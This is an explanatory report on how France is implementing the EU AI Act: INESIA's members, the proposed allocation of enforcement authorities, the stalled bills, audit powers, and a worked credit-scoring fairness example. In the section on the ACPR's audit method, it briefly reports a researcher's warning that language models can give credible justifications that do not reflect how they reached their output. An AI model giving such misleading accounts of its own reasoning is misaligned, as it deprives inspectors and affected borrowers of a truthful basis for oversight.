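# INESIA's role in implementing the EU AI Act in France

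## What INESIA is and what the AI Act requires of France

The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The French government announced it on 31 January 2025. It brings together four existing public bodies that test AI systems, study their risks and advise the state. INESIA is not an authority under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), so it has no power under that law to order a product off the market or fine its maker. Those powers belong to authorities that each member state must name and, for general-purpose models such as large language models, to the European Commission.

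In French, the Act's enforcers are called *autorités de surveillance du marché* (market surveillance authorities), and INESIA is not one of them. Press coverage can blur this distinction. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) refers to a national "surveillance" institute and carries a photograph of the head of one of the two offices that run INESIA.

### Members, management and resources

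Indiplomacy reported that Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA in the run-up to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. The SGDSN, the Prime Minister's general secretariat for defence and national security, runs the institute jointly with the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which handles industrial policy and helps French companies grow.

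Its four members do different work. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, is the national authority on cyber questions linked to AI. It works on certifying security products that contain AI, and it helps public administrations and regulated operators secure the AI systems they use. Inria, the computer science research institute, supplies research. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) announced a 13.5 million euro programme on AI evaluation, but this money is for Inria's programme and is not INESIA's budget.

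PEReN is the state's team of digital regulation experts. It builds tools and writes studies for the departments that regulate online platforms, and it reports jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. At the end of 2021, according to PEReN, parliament also let independent regulators call on it, including the data protection authority (CNIL) and the audiovisual and online content regulator (Arcom). This arrangement predates INESIA and does not depend on it.

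The fourth member, LNE, is the national testing laboratory and has the longest record of hands-on evaluation among the members. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics. Nearly all of that work predates the AI Act, so this self-reported count is little evidence of how well the laboratory would check a system against the Act's particular requirements.

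INESIA has three lines of work: support for regulation and security, systemic risks (the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause), and performance and reliability. At the launch, LNE described them slightly differently, as evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and "regulation support". The launch statement promised this support without setting a number of tests or a deadline for answering a regulator, and it gave regulators no right to have a system examined.

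Funding and staffing are the least documented parts of the arrangement. LNE's statement mentions backing from France 2030, the state's investment programme, but gives no legal form, headcount or budget. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the institute's mission is to bring together existing specialist bodies. The people who run tests for a regulator would therefore most likely be employees of one of the four members, with other work to do. This matters when judging INESIA's capacity, because a member's achievements are not automatically INESIA's, and a member can help a regulator without INESIA's involvement.

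In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle called INESIA a first in Europe. That is true only if "Europe" means the European Union, because LNE's statement lists the United Kingdom among the countries with AI safety institutes that France was joining.

### What the Act regulates

Most duties under the AI Act depend on a system's purpose. The same image-recognition software can face almost no obligations when it sorts holiday photographs and many when police use it to identify people. The Act has four main groups of rules.

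The first is a list of prohibited practices. Nobody may sell or use AI in the EU to manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, to exploit the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, or to score citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The list also covers scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. With narrow exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition in public places.

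Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems, which remain legal under strict conditions. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness, controlling borders or assisting judges. A provider may conclude that its system is exempt from this category because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider must document that conclusion, and systems that profile individuals cannot be exempt. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, for instance on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

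The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and make sure the system logs its operation. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. For some biometric systems and many regulated products, a notified body (an officially approved certifier) has to take part. In France, a public authority will therefore often look at an Annex III system for the first time when it is already in use. The authority will have to judge from the provider's file and its own tests whether "appropriate" accuracy was achieved, and few regulators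 have people who can do that.

The Act also imposes lighter transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound and text in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models because their makers cannot know every way others will use them. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this class. Providers of these models must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and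 report serious incidents.

### What falls to Paris and what to Brussels

Member states enforce the rules on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency through two kinds of national competent authority. Market surveillance authorities check systems that are on the market or in use, and can demand documents and data, require corrections and have a system withdrawn. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the notified bodies. Each country also sets its own rules on penalties within the Act's ceilings, which reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, with the higher figure applying to large companies.

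The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The 2026 AI omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) widened the Office's powers. The Commission also writes guidelines and asks the European standards bodies for the technical standards that will detail the requirements for high-risk systems. Member states advise the Commission through the AI Board, where each has one representative.

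Article 70 requires each member state to establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and to name one market surveillance authority as the single point of contact for the public and for other governments. A member state may divide the work among several bodies, so it can use its existing regulators. The deadline was 2 August 2025.

The authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". For most of the Act, this rule concerns how they act and does not oblige a country to create bodies outside the government, so a ministry's directorate can qualify. Article 70 requires them to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the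 relevant standards and law. Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on the authorities' resources every two years.

This last group of demands gives INESIA a place in the Act's implementation. A consumer protection office or a banking supervisor is unlikely to hire a full team of machine-learning testers, and a dozen offices hiring separately would compete for the same few people. Sharing expertise is an obvious remedy. In September 2025, after the deadline, France's consumer protection and enterprise directorates proposed a list of national authorities, which still needed parliament's approval (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). Their scheme assigned shared technical support to ANSSI and PEReN, two of INESIA's four members. Such help can fill gaps in skill, but the state and its designated authorities keep the legal duty to be adequately equipped and the responsibility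 for any decision based on another body's tests.

### The timetable after the AI omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards. The final compromise replaced that condition with fixed dates, according to the banking and insurance supervisor ACPR (2026).

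| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for Annex III high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
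| 2 August 2028 | Rules for Annex I high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2027) |

The omnibus gave regulators sixteen more months to prepare for the high-risk rules under Annex III and twelve more for those under Annex I. It did not help countries that were late in naming their authorities, because that deadline had passed before the Commission proposed the omnibus. French authorities still have work to do before the high-risk rules apply, since the prohibitions took effect two days after INESIA's launch and most of the transparency duties in August 2026.

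### A coordinating structure or a statutory authority

In January 2024, a year before INESIA's launch, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024) proposed a stronger body, a French AI authority that would start as an evaluation centre and later gain powers set by statute. The Paris think tank drew on the first global AI summit, in November 2023, where 28 countries, including France, committed to evaluating AI risks and governing AI according to them. Britain and the United States then focused on the national security risks of the most advanced models, without imposing rules in advance, while other governments chose binding law. Institut Montaigne regarded evaluation as a key tool for the international governance then taking shape.

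The plan has considerable merit. A testing body with its own statute can have a right of access to systems, whereas INESIA has to rely on a company's consent or a regulator's powers. The body would have its own budget line and staff, and parliament could hold it to account for both. It would also be somewhat independent of the ministries, whereas the DGE both promotes French AI companies and co-manages the institute that may evaluate their products. Gathering testers before passing a law is sensible because a competent team takes years to build. INESIA looks much like that first step, but it has no statute of its own.

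The coordinating structure could start work quickly because LNE's laboratories and ANSSI's engineers were already in place. It also suits the AI Act, whose high-risk rules apply in banks, hospitals, schools and courts, because a single AI authority would have to learn each of those sectors or share the work with the regulators who know them. There is also a precedent for keeping technical experts separate from the officials who make decisions. According to PEReN, the Commission chose a similar model for its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which gives technical support to the Commission's enforcement of the EU's digital services rules.

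The Act has weakened one part of the case for a statutory body. Much of the interest in evaluation in 2023 and early 2024 concerned frontier models. Under the Act, the Commission supervises those models, and a French authority would have had no enforcement powers of its own over them. The argument about access, money and continuity remains, and the record of French AI policy gives some reason for concern. The Cour des comptes, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), found the governance of the national AI strategy still complex, despite several examples of successful coordination. It also found that only 35% of the funding for the strategy's 2023–2025 phase had been used by 30 June 2025, largely because most schemes were slow to start. These findings concern the strategy as a whole, not INESIA specifically, but an institute that depends on four members and two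 supervising offices is exposed to the same kind of delay. Because INESIA has no published budget of its own, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a regulator's request would get priority over the members' other work.

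## How France is choosing the authorities that will enforce the Act

As of early December 2026, France has a detailed plan for enforcing the AI Act but still no law that puts it into effect. The DGCCRF and the DGE published the plan on 9 September 2025, five weeks after the deadline for naming authorities. It divides the work among seventeen existing bodies, including the data protection authority and the Cour de cassation (France's highest court for civil and criminal cases), but not INESIA.

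### The September 2025 scheme

Two directorates of the economy ministry would coordinate the scheme. The DGE would handle strategy and represent France on the AI Board. The DGCCRF would coordinate daily operations, act as the single contact point, and represent the French market surveillance authorities in the Board's sub-group for coordinating such bodies across Europe.

| Rules | Subject | Proposed authority |
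|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Prohibited practices | Crime prediction, face scraping, emotion inference at work or school, biometric categorisation, live biometric identification by police | CNIL |
| Transparency | Chatbots, synthetic content, deepfakes | DGCCRF and Arcom |
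| Transparency | AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Arcom |
| Transparency | Emotion recognition, biometric categorisation | CNIL |
| Annex III | Biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, borders, most essential services | CNIL |
| Annex III | Vocational training | DGCCRF |
| Annex III | Financial services supplied by financial institutions | ACPR |
| Annex III | Critical infrastructure | Defence and security officials of the economy and ecology ministries |
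| Annex III | Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |
| Annex III | Systems used by the courts | Conseil d’Etat, Cour de cassation, Cour des comptes (CNIL for other justice systems) |
| Annex I | Medical devices | ANSM (medicines agency) and DGCCRF |
| Annex I | Radio equipment | ANFR (radio frequency agency) and DGCCRF |
| Annex I | Toys | DGCCRF |
| Annex I | Machinery, protective equipment | Labour directorate, agriculture ministry and DGCCRF |
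| Annex I | Pressure equipment, gas appliances, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Risk prevention directorate (with DGCCRF for pressure equipment) |
| Annex I | Lifts, cableways, pleasure craft | Housing, transport and maritime directorates respectively |

The scheme is less scattered than one might expect with seventeen bodies, because most of them would deal with one family of products or one kind of institution, and the CNIL would supervise most of Annex III. The difficulty is with subjects assigned to two bodies. The scheme has no rule for deciding whether the DGCCRF or Arcom should take a given chatbot or deepfake case.

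### A recruitment tool and a credit score

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the CNIL would be the market surveillance authority once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. If the software includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, the DGCCRF and Arcom would enforce the duty to tell them they are dealing with a machine. An employer who then used the software to read employees' emotions would be breaking one of the Act's prohibitions, and the CNIL would handle that case too. If the company also built the general-purpose model underlying the software, the AI Office could supervise it instead of the French authorities, as it does for most such systems.

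The ACPR would supervise banks' credit-scoring systems. At a July 2026 briefing for banks and insurers, it summarised the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, any AI system that assesses creditworthiness for access to essential services is high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. The draft excludes systems used only to set the interest rate, systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, and internal models used only to calculate a bank's own prudential risks. If a bank splits the work among several programs, the draft treats them as one system when their combined results can significantly influence a decision about an individual.

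Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern machine learning. The ACPR considers the Commission's guidance ambiguous about whether such methods count as AI. The European banking and insurance authorities and the European Central Bank sought a change through the AI omnibus but failed. Until the Commission settles the point, a bank and its supervisor may disagree about whether the Act covers an ordinary credit score. Data protection law would apply either way, so the CNIL would still have an interest in the system.

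### Two bills and no law

The scheme needs legislation because French authorities cannot enter premises or impose fines without a legal basis. Drafting started late. In a letter of 4 August 2025, two days after the deadline for naming authorities, the DGE asked Arcep, the telecoms regulator, for its opinion on one of the AI articles. Arcep's *Avis n° 2025-1765* (2025) describes a series of draft articles that would give national authorities their powers, including one that would put the ANFR in charge of AI in radio equipment.

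Those articles were missing when the bill reached the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a committee summary of 4 February, Article 24 stated only that AI systems were subject to the AI Act. That was already true, since EU regulations apply directly. The government was to add the authorities by amendment, and the committee considered it essential that the full chamber could debate how work would be divided among Arcom, the CNIL, the DGE and the DGCCRF. In its opinion on the same bill, the Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on draft laws, had objected that some provisions copied out EU regulations. National law may add only what is strictly necessary to implement a regulation.

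The Sénat passed the amended bill at first reading on 18 February 2026. The adopted text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026), writes powers into the laws that already govern each body or sector rather than listing all the authorities in one place. Article 24 quinquies amends the consumer code for the DGCCRF, and Article 24 nonies amends the public health code for the ANSM. Article 24 ter gives the three high courts control of AI used in judging cases, as an exception to the CNIL's general competence for such systems. For critical infrastructure, Article 24 septies sets out the powers but leaves the choice of authority to a later decree.

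The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which normally means one reading in each house, but on 1 July the ACPR still described its designation as an assumption that parliament had yet to confirm.

The economy minister presented a second DDADUE bill on 25 November, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). On 3 December, the legal news service actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported that the government had just tabled it, although the first bill had still not been adopted. The new bill's 52 articles cover subjects ranging from foreign investment screening to environmental criminal law, including the AI Act. On 25 November, the official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, listed only the bill and its preparatory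 documents, with no parliamentary steps.

Both bills cover the AI authorities alongside unrelated subjects, so a dispute over fuel or investment rules can delay the CNIL's powers over recruitment software. The second bill also does not have to repeat the wording the Sénat approved in February.

### Powers and fines in the Sénat's text

The Sénat's version sets out its most complete powers in the chapter on critical infrastructure. If inspectors found that a high-risk system was dangerous or broke the rules, they would give the operator at least ten working days to respond. They could then order a correction, suspend, ban or recall the system, or have warnings issued. Before imposing a fine, the authority would explain its reasons in writing and give the company a month to comment. Ignoring an order could bring a further fine, up to the ceiling for the original breach.

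The maximum fines come from Article 99 of the Act, which sets one ceiling for prohibited practices, a lower one of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for most other breaches, and a third of 7.5 million euros or 1% for giving authorities false information. Article 99 does not expressly list every duty. The Sénat's text fills some of the gaps by applying the 3% ceiling to failures to monitor a system after sale, report serious incidents or explain an individual decision, and the 1% ceiling to failure to cooperate with an authority.

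The bodies supervising AI in the courts could investigate and order changes, but the state would be exempt from their fines and periodic penalty payments. Since the state runs the courts, these bodies would have to rely mainly on orders and warnings.

### What the texts provide for INESIA's members

The September 2025 scheme lists ANSSI and PEReN as *socles de compétences techniques mutualisées* (pooled technical skills) and does not mention INESIA, Inria or LNE. The ACPR's July presentation also listed PEReN and ANSSI as pooled skills, and it put INESIA with Inria among research institutes.

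Article 55-3 in the Sénat's text would give this entry a legal basis. Market surveillance authorities could call on PEReN, which the article identifies only by reference to a 2021 law, and send it confidential documents, computer code and data. A written agreement could set the rules on confidentiality. PEReN would have to ensure that its staff took any oath and held any authorisation that the regulator's investigation required. ANSSI could receive the same kinds of material, but only to help check compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

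This article does not name INESIA or its other two members. Authorities may "notably" use PEReN and ANSSI, which leaves room for other experts, but only those two are expressly permitted to receive a company's code and data. If a regulator wanted LNE to test a hiring system, it would need another legal basis for sharing that material. The critical infrastructure chapter provides one by letting inspectors call on any qualified person. This limits INESIA's coordinating role in practice, because it can propose a joint test by all four members, but two of them may lack access to the evidence.

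### What the delay prevents

Companies must already obey the rules in force, because an EU regulation binds them directly, but France has no authority able to enforce those rules under the Act. This gap has affected the rules on prohibited practices since 2025 and the transparency duties since August 2026. *Intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2026) described the transparency duties just before they began.

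The two directorates drew up their plan before the omnibus banned "nudification" systems, which produce fake nude images of people. The CNIL therefore wrote "ARCOM ?" beside the ban in its slides at the ACPR meeting, which gave 2 December 2026 as the starting date.

Delay also affects companies that want to comply. The Sénat's text would authorise the government, within six months of the law's promulgation, to set the rules for regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out new systems under supervision. The EU deadline for sandboxes is 2 August 2027, according to the CNIL's calendar. If the second bill keeps the six-month limit and the government uses all of it, parliament would have to finish by early February 2027 to meet that deadline.

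Existing law fills part of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the CNIL can already investigate whether a company's recruitment tool uses applicants' data lawfully and fine the company up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover. The DGCCRF can pursue a company whose chatbot misleads consumers for unfair commercial practices. Product regulators keep their ordinary powers, so the ANSM can act against a dangerous medical device whether or not it contains AI. In finance, the ACPR says that its rules apply whatever technology a bank uses, and that it already has powers over AI but does not yet use them in practice.

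Regulators can use these powers only when a company breaks some other law. If a company handles personal data lawfully and misleads no customer, but fails to mark its synthetic images in a machine-readable form, data protection and consumer law offer little recourse. The delay therefore does the most harm to enforcement of the transparency duties, which are new and already apply. France still has a year before the duties for high-risk systems apply, but its regulators cannot easily justify hiring staff for powers they do not hold.

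The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a country that does not carry out EU law, and these can reach the Court of Justice. In February 2026 the Sénat's committee traced two other articles of the first bill, on unfair commercial practices, to procedures that the Commission had started. It mentioned no such procedure concerning the AI authorities.

### Several regulators or one

The argument for sector regulators is strongest where the AI is part of something they already inspect. Arcep found it coherent to extend the consumer inspectors' powers over radio equipment to the AI inside it, and noted that the ANFR already checks the same products. In finance, the ACPR thinks the Act's requirements closely match sector rules, and wants one framework for supervising both. It also points out that banks and insurers use AI most in areas other than the Act's two financial uses, credit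 scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A separate AI authority would see only those two uses, while the ACPR can look at all of a bank's models. The courts are a special case, since few people would want an administrative agency to oversee the tools judges use to decide cases against the administration.

A single authority could build up one team of testers and one interpretation of vague terms such as "appropriate" accuracy. It would also have been simpler to legislate for, at least on paper, whereas the Sénat's text has to amend at least nine legal codes to equip the various bodies.

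On balance, the sector approach looks right for regulated products, finance and the courts, but much less convincing for chatbots and deepfakes, which appear in every sector and would have two supervisors. Article 55-2 in the Sénat's text would let authorities share files despite professional secrecy and require them to warn one another before prosecuting or fining a company. That should prevent double punishment, but the DGCCRF and Arcom could still each leave a difficult case to the other. A small amendment could name one of them as the lead.

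The CNIL's workload is a larger worry. Besides supervising most of Annex III, it would certify biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities before use and then, as market surveillance authority, monitor them. Félicien Vallet, the head of its AI service, told the ACPR's meeting in July that the service had seven people: two with doctorates in AI, one with a doctorate in cognitive science, two AI engineers and two lawyers. Other CNIL departments can carry out inspections and handle complaints, but seven specialists cannot thoroughly test hiring, education, border and police systems without outside help.

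## How INESIA can help authorities examine high-risk systems

The high-risk rules will give French regulators wide access to companies' systems, and INESIA's members can help them assess what they find. So far, the members' documented help has mainly been advice on methods. No member has yet tested a system for a French authority using the Act's high-risk powers, which do not apply until December 2027.

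### From a complaint to a decision

Suppose a bank refuses several people a loan, and they complain to the ACPR that the bank's scoring software is unfair. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone report a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority. If the bank bought the software from a specialist firm, the ACPR would have to deal with both companies, since that firm holds the development data and the bank holds the operating logs.

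Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must also work with the public bodies that protect them, such as the CNIL for personal data.

Article 74 gives the authority access, including remote access, to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its task requires. A bank supervisor can check that the technical file is complete and discusses possible discriminatory effects, but judging whether hundreds of thousands of old loan files are a sound basis for a credit score requires a statistician.

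The authority can also test the system itself. The Union européenne's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024) places the AI Act within the EU's existing product safety framework (recital 9 of the official French text). That framework lets inspectors arrive unannounced, obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act also lets them inspect and sample remotely. In the credit case, the ACPR could submit thousands of invented applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores. It would need someone to make the applications realistic, since a model can behave oddly on combinations of age, income and address that no real customer has.

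The authority can request source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for the request and show that it needs the code to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Poor early testing would therefore weaken a later request, because the provider could point to a check that the authority never made. With a neural network, the code may also add little, since most of the system's behaviour depends on parameters learned from data.

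If the ACPR found a breach, it would order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator failed to act, the ACPR could provisionally restrict or ban the system in France and would notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure would stand if none of them objected within three months. Article 82 also allows an authority to demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

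Fifteen working days is very little time to retrain a model and check the result. A regulator should therefore find a laboratory and negotiate a confidentiality agreement before its first case. If it waited until the fifteen days had started, it would probably have to take the company's word that the correction worked.

Authorities may also get help from the EU. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more AI testing support structures, which will test systems for national authorities, develop methods and give independent technical advice. The general market surveillance rules allow a member state's public laboratory to take on this kind of role, so an INESIA member could in principle be designated. A single European test makes sense for a product sold in twenty countries, but a national team is likely to be more practical for a French bank's own model when the files are in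 French and the deadline is weeks away.

### Help already given and help still to come

The best-documented help to a future AI Act authority concerns fairness in finance. In *L’équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier*, an ACPR discussion paper, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) thank two reviewers from PEReN, two from the CNIL and one from Inria. The Inria reviewer, the statistician Jean-Michel Loubes, also spoke at the ACPR's July 2026 meeting for banks and insurers. The programme introduced him as an Inria research director, while his slides added the title of scientific director of the national AI evaluation institute. It is hard to tell whether the help came from Inria or INESIA, though the difference may not matter much to the ACPR.

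INESIA has no legal personality, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, so a regulator that needs a contract would have to sign it with one of INESIA's members. The ACPR distinguishes between pooled technical skills and research institutes, which suggests that PEReN and ANSSI are the natural partners for a particular case, while Inria and INESIA are more obvious sources of methods.

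Some of this cooperation is older than the institute. Inria had agreements with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for several years before 2025, and its RegalIA project on auditing algorithms already worked with PEReN. INESIA itself published its first work only on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama.

Inria's AI evaluation programme could eventually supply the tested tools that regulators lack most. Inria announced it on 22 September 2026, with 13.5 million euros to assess the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST. Inria runs it as the state's programme agency for digital research. Loubes presented the programme alongside INESIA at the ACPR's meeting in July. He wanted France to be able to evaluate models before deployment, check their compliance and depend less on foreign evaluation tools. The research is supposed to produce tools, protocols and a platform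 that market surveillance authorities and companies can use directly.

These are plans, and the timetable is tight because the Annex III rules start a little over fourteen months after Inria's announcement. A research team can write useful software in that time, but an inspector also needs to know its error rate and be able to defend it in court.

ANSSI starts from an established method for ordinary security products. Licensed laboratories check whether a product performs its stated security functions and try to break it, and the agency then decides whether to certify it. AI systems are also exposed to attacks that need no flaw in the code, such as corrupting the training data or slightly altering an input to change the result. ANSSI is in heavy demand to assess products containing AI, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). In August it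 invited bids for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations, in connection with a working group called Sepia. The request is good practice, but it also suggests that the agency had not settled its method for AI.

LNE's strength is measurement. It can run a system on controlled data, count its errors and see how they change as conditions get worse. It also offers to certify the processes companies use to design and test AI. Of the four members, it is best placed to rerun a provider's accuracy tests, if the regulator has a legal basis for sharing the material.

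### The ACPR's audit method

Among the future French authorities, the ACPR has set out its preparations in unusual detail. In a speech, Beau (2026) confirmed that it was preparing for its new role. Its road map covers how to collect information, rate risks, choose which systems to inspect, and audit them.

Banks and insurers will have to build the skills to prove that they meet the requirements, and the ACPR will check that their controls work. The ACPR therefore won't have to rebuild every model. But companies will choose the evidence, so inspectors need enough expertise to notice when a test makes a system look better than it is.

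The method has four priority areas. For performance and robustness, an auditor would check whether a score still predicts default on new data and under different economic conditions. LNE or PEReN could repeat the bank's tests. For cybersecurity and privacy, Loubes's questions include whether an attacker could block the system or extract information from it. ANSSI is the natural partner for security, and the CNIL for personal data.

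Explainability is less developed. The ACPR distinguishes between producing an explanation, which usually means approximating how the model behaves, and presenting it in a form that suits its audience, such as a refused borrower or a model validator. Loubes warned that language models can produce a credible justification that does not reflect how they reached their output. An inspector therefore cannot rely on such a system's own explanation of why it refused a loan. The ACPR started inviting companies to workshops on explainability in summer 2026 and planned a discussion paper for late 2026 or early 2027.

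The fourth area is fairness, which the ACPR considers probably the newest to it.

### A fairness audit with numbers

Loubes used a bank's risk score as his example. One neural network, pretrained for general purposes, converts an application into numbers. A second, trained on more than 500,000 files, turns those numbers into a score. The score rises from 9% to 12% and then 14% over successive slides. Loubes concluded that banks can no longer make an AI model fair by withholding sensitive characteristics.

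An insurance example from the same ACPR meeting helps explain why. In one motor insurance dataset, 8.94% of men and 8.20% of women made a claim. A simple statistical model that did not use sex still predicted different rates for men and women, because it had almost reconstructed sex from ten other variables.

An auditor therefore has to compare outcomes by group. Chhun and colleagues give figures that fit a score like Loubes's once the bank sets an approval cut-off. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay, and group B has 100, of whom 50 would repay. The bank approves 80 people in group A, of whom 76 would repay, and 40 in group B, of whom 38 would repay.

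One common measure is the true positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank approves:

- Group A: 76 / 80 = 95%
- Group B: 38 / 50 = 76%

The bank refuses 24% of creditworthy people in group B and 5% of those in group A, a gap of 19 percentage points. This looks like strong evidence against the bank, but it can make a serious case that its decisions are equally reliable for both groups. In each group, 95% of the borrowers it approves repay, and 80% of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted.

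The bank could instead set its cut-offs to give both groups the same error rates. The table compares the results.

| Measure | Equal reliability, group A | Equal reliability, group B | Equal error rates, group A | Equal error rates, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80% | 40% | 74% | 50% |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 95% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Other applicants approved | 20% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
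| Approved borrowers who repay | 95% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Refused applicants who would default | 80% | 80% | 69% | 90% |

Equalising the error rates removes the 19-point gap, but approved borrowers in group B now default more often than those in group A. Better programming would not fix this. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *t* the approval rate among those people and *f* the approval rate among the rest, the share of approved borrowers who repay is:

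*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *t* is 90% and *f* is 10% for everyone, the result is 97% when *p* is 80% and 90% when *p* is 50%. When the groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes, the bank cannot equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its decisions.

The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk. The tool's defenders replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

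For the French bank, the 19-point gap is a good reason to investigate further but does not establish a breach. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no maximum gap, and the ACPR sees no universal threshold. Anti-discrimination law allows different treatment on objective and relevant grounds, such as income or existing debt. Consumer credit rules also complicate the assessment, because they aim mainly to stop banks lending to people who cannot repay, while the Act focuses more on exclusion.

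Chhun and colleagues therefore distinguish between a disparity, which is a difference between groups, a bias, which is a departure from a stated norm, and discrimination, which is a bias that is unacceptable in its legal and practical context. An Inria or PEReN specialist can measure the disparity, but the ACPR has to choose the norm and decide whether the bank has broken the law.

Specialists can also help find the cause. In this example, the two groups' repayment rates differ by 30 points. The bank's original cut-offs produce a 40-point gap in approvals, so its system amplifies the difference. With equal error rates, the approval gap falls to 24 points. This amplification is a reason to examine how the bank trained the model or set its cut-offs. If the repayment and approval gaps had been about the same, the data would be the better place to start.

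Real cases are harder to assess. With so few applicants, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 19-point gap runs from about 6 to 32 points. A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the auditor has to estimate how many would have in order to calculate the true positive rate. The bank may not know its customers' ethnic origin either, and the AI omnibus allows it to process such sensitive data to detect bias only when strictly necessary. Finally, a model can treat men and women similarly overall and still disadvantage women under 25. To check for this, the auditor has to split the sample into smaller groups, which makes each estimate less certain.

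### Standards, staff and conflicts of interest

Harmonised standards should eventually settle some of these choices. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them on subjects including data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In July 2026 the ACPR was still waiting for these standards, and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Chhun and colleagues doubt that standards meant to apply across all sectors will resolve questions specific to finance.

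Without standards, each regulator has to choose its own measure, test data and pass mark, and a company's lawyers can challenge every choice. INESIA could reduce this problem by having its members publish common test protocols before December 2027. Companies could still prove compliance in another way, but the CNIL and the ACPR would start from the same method when examining similar systems.

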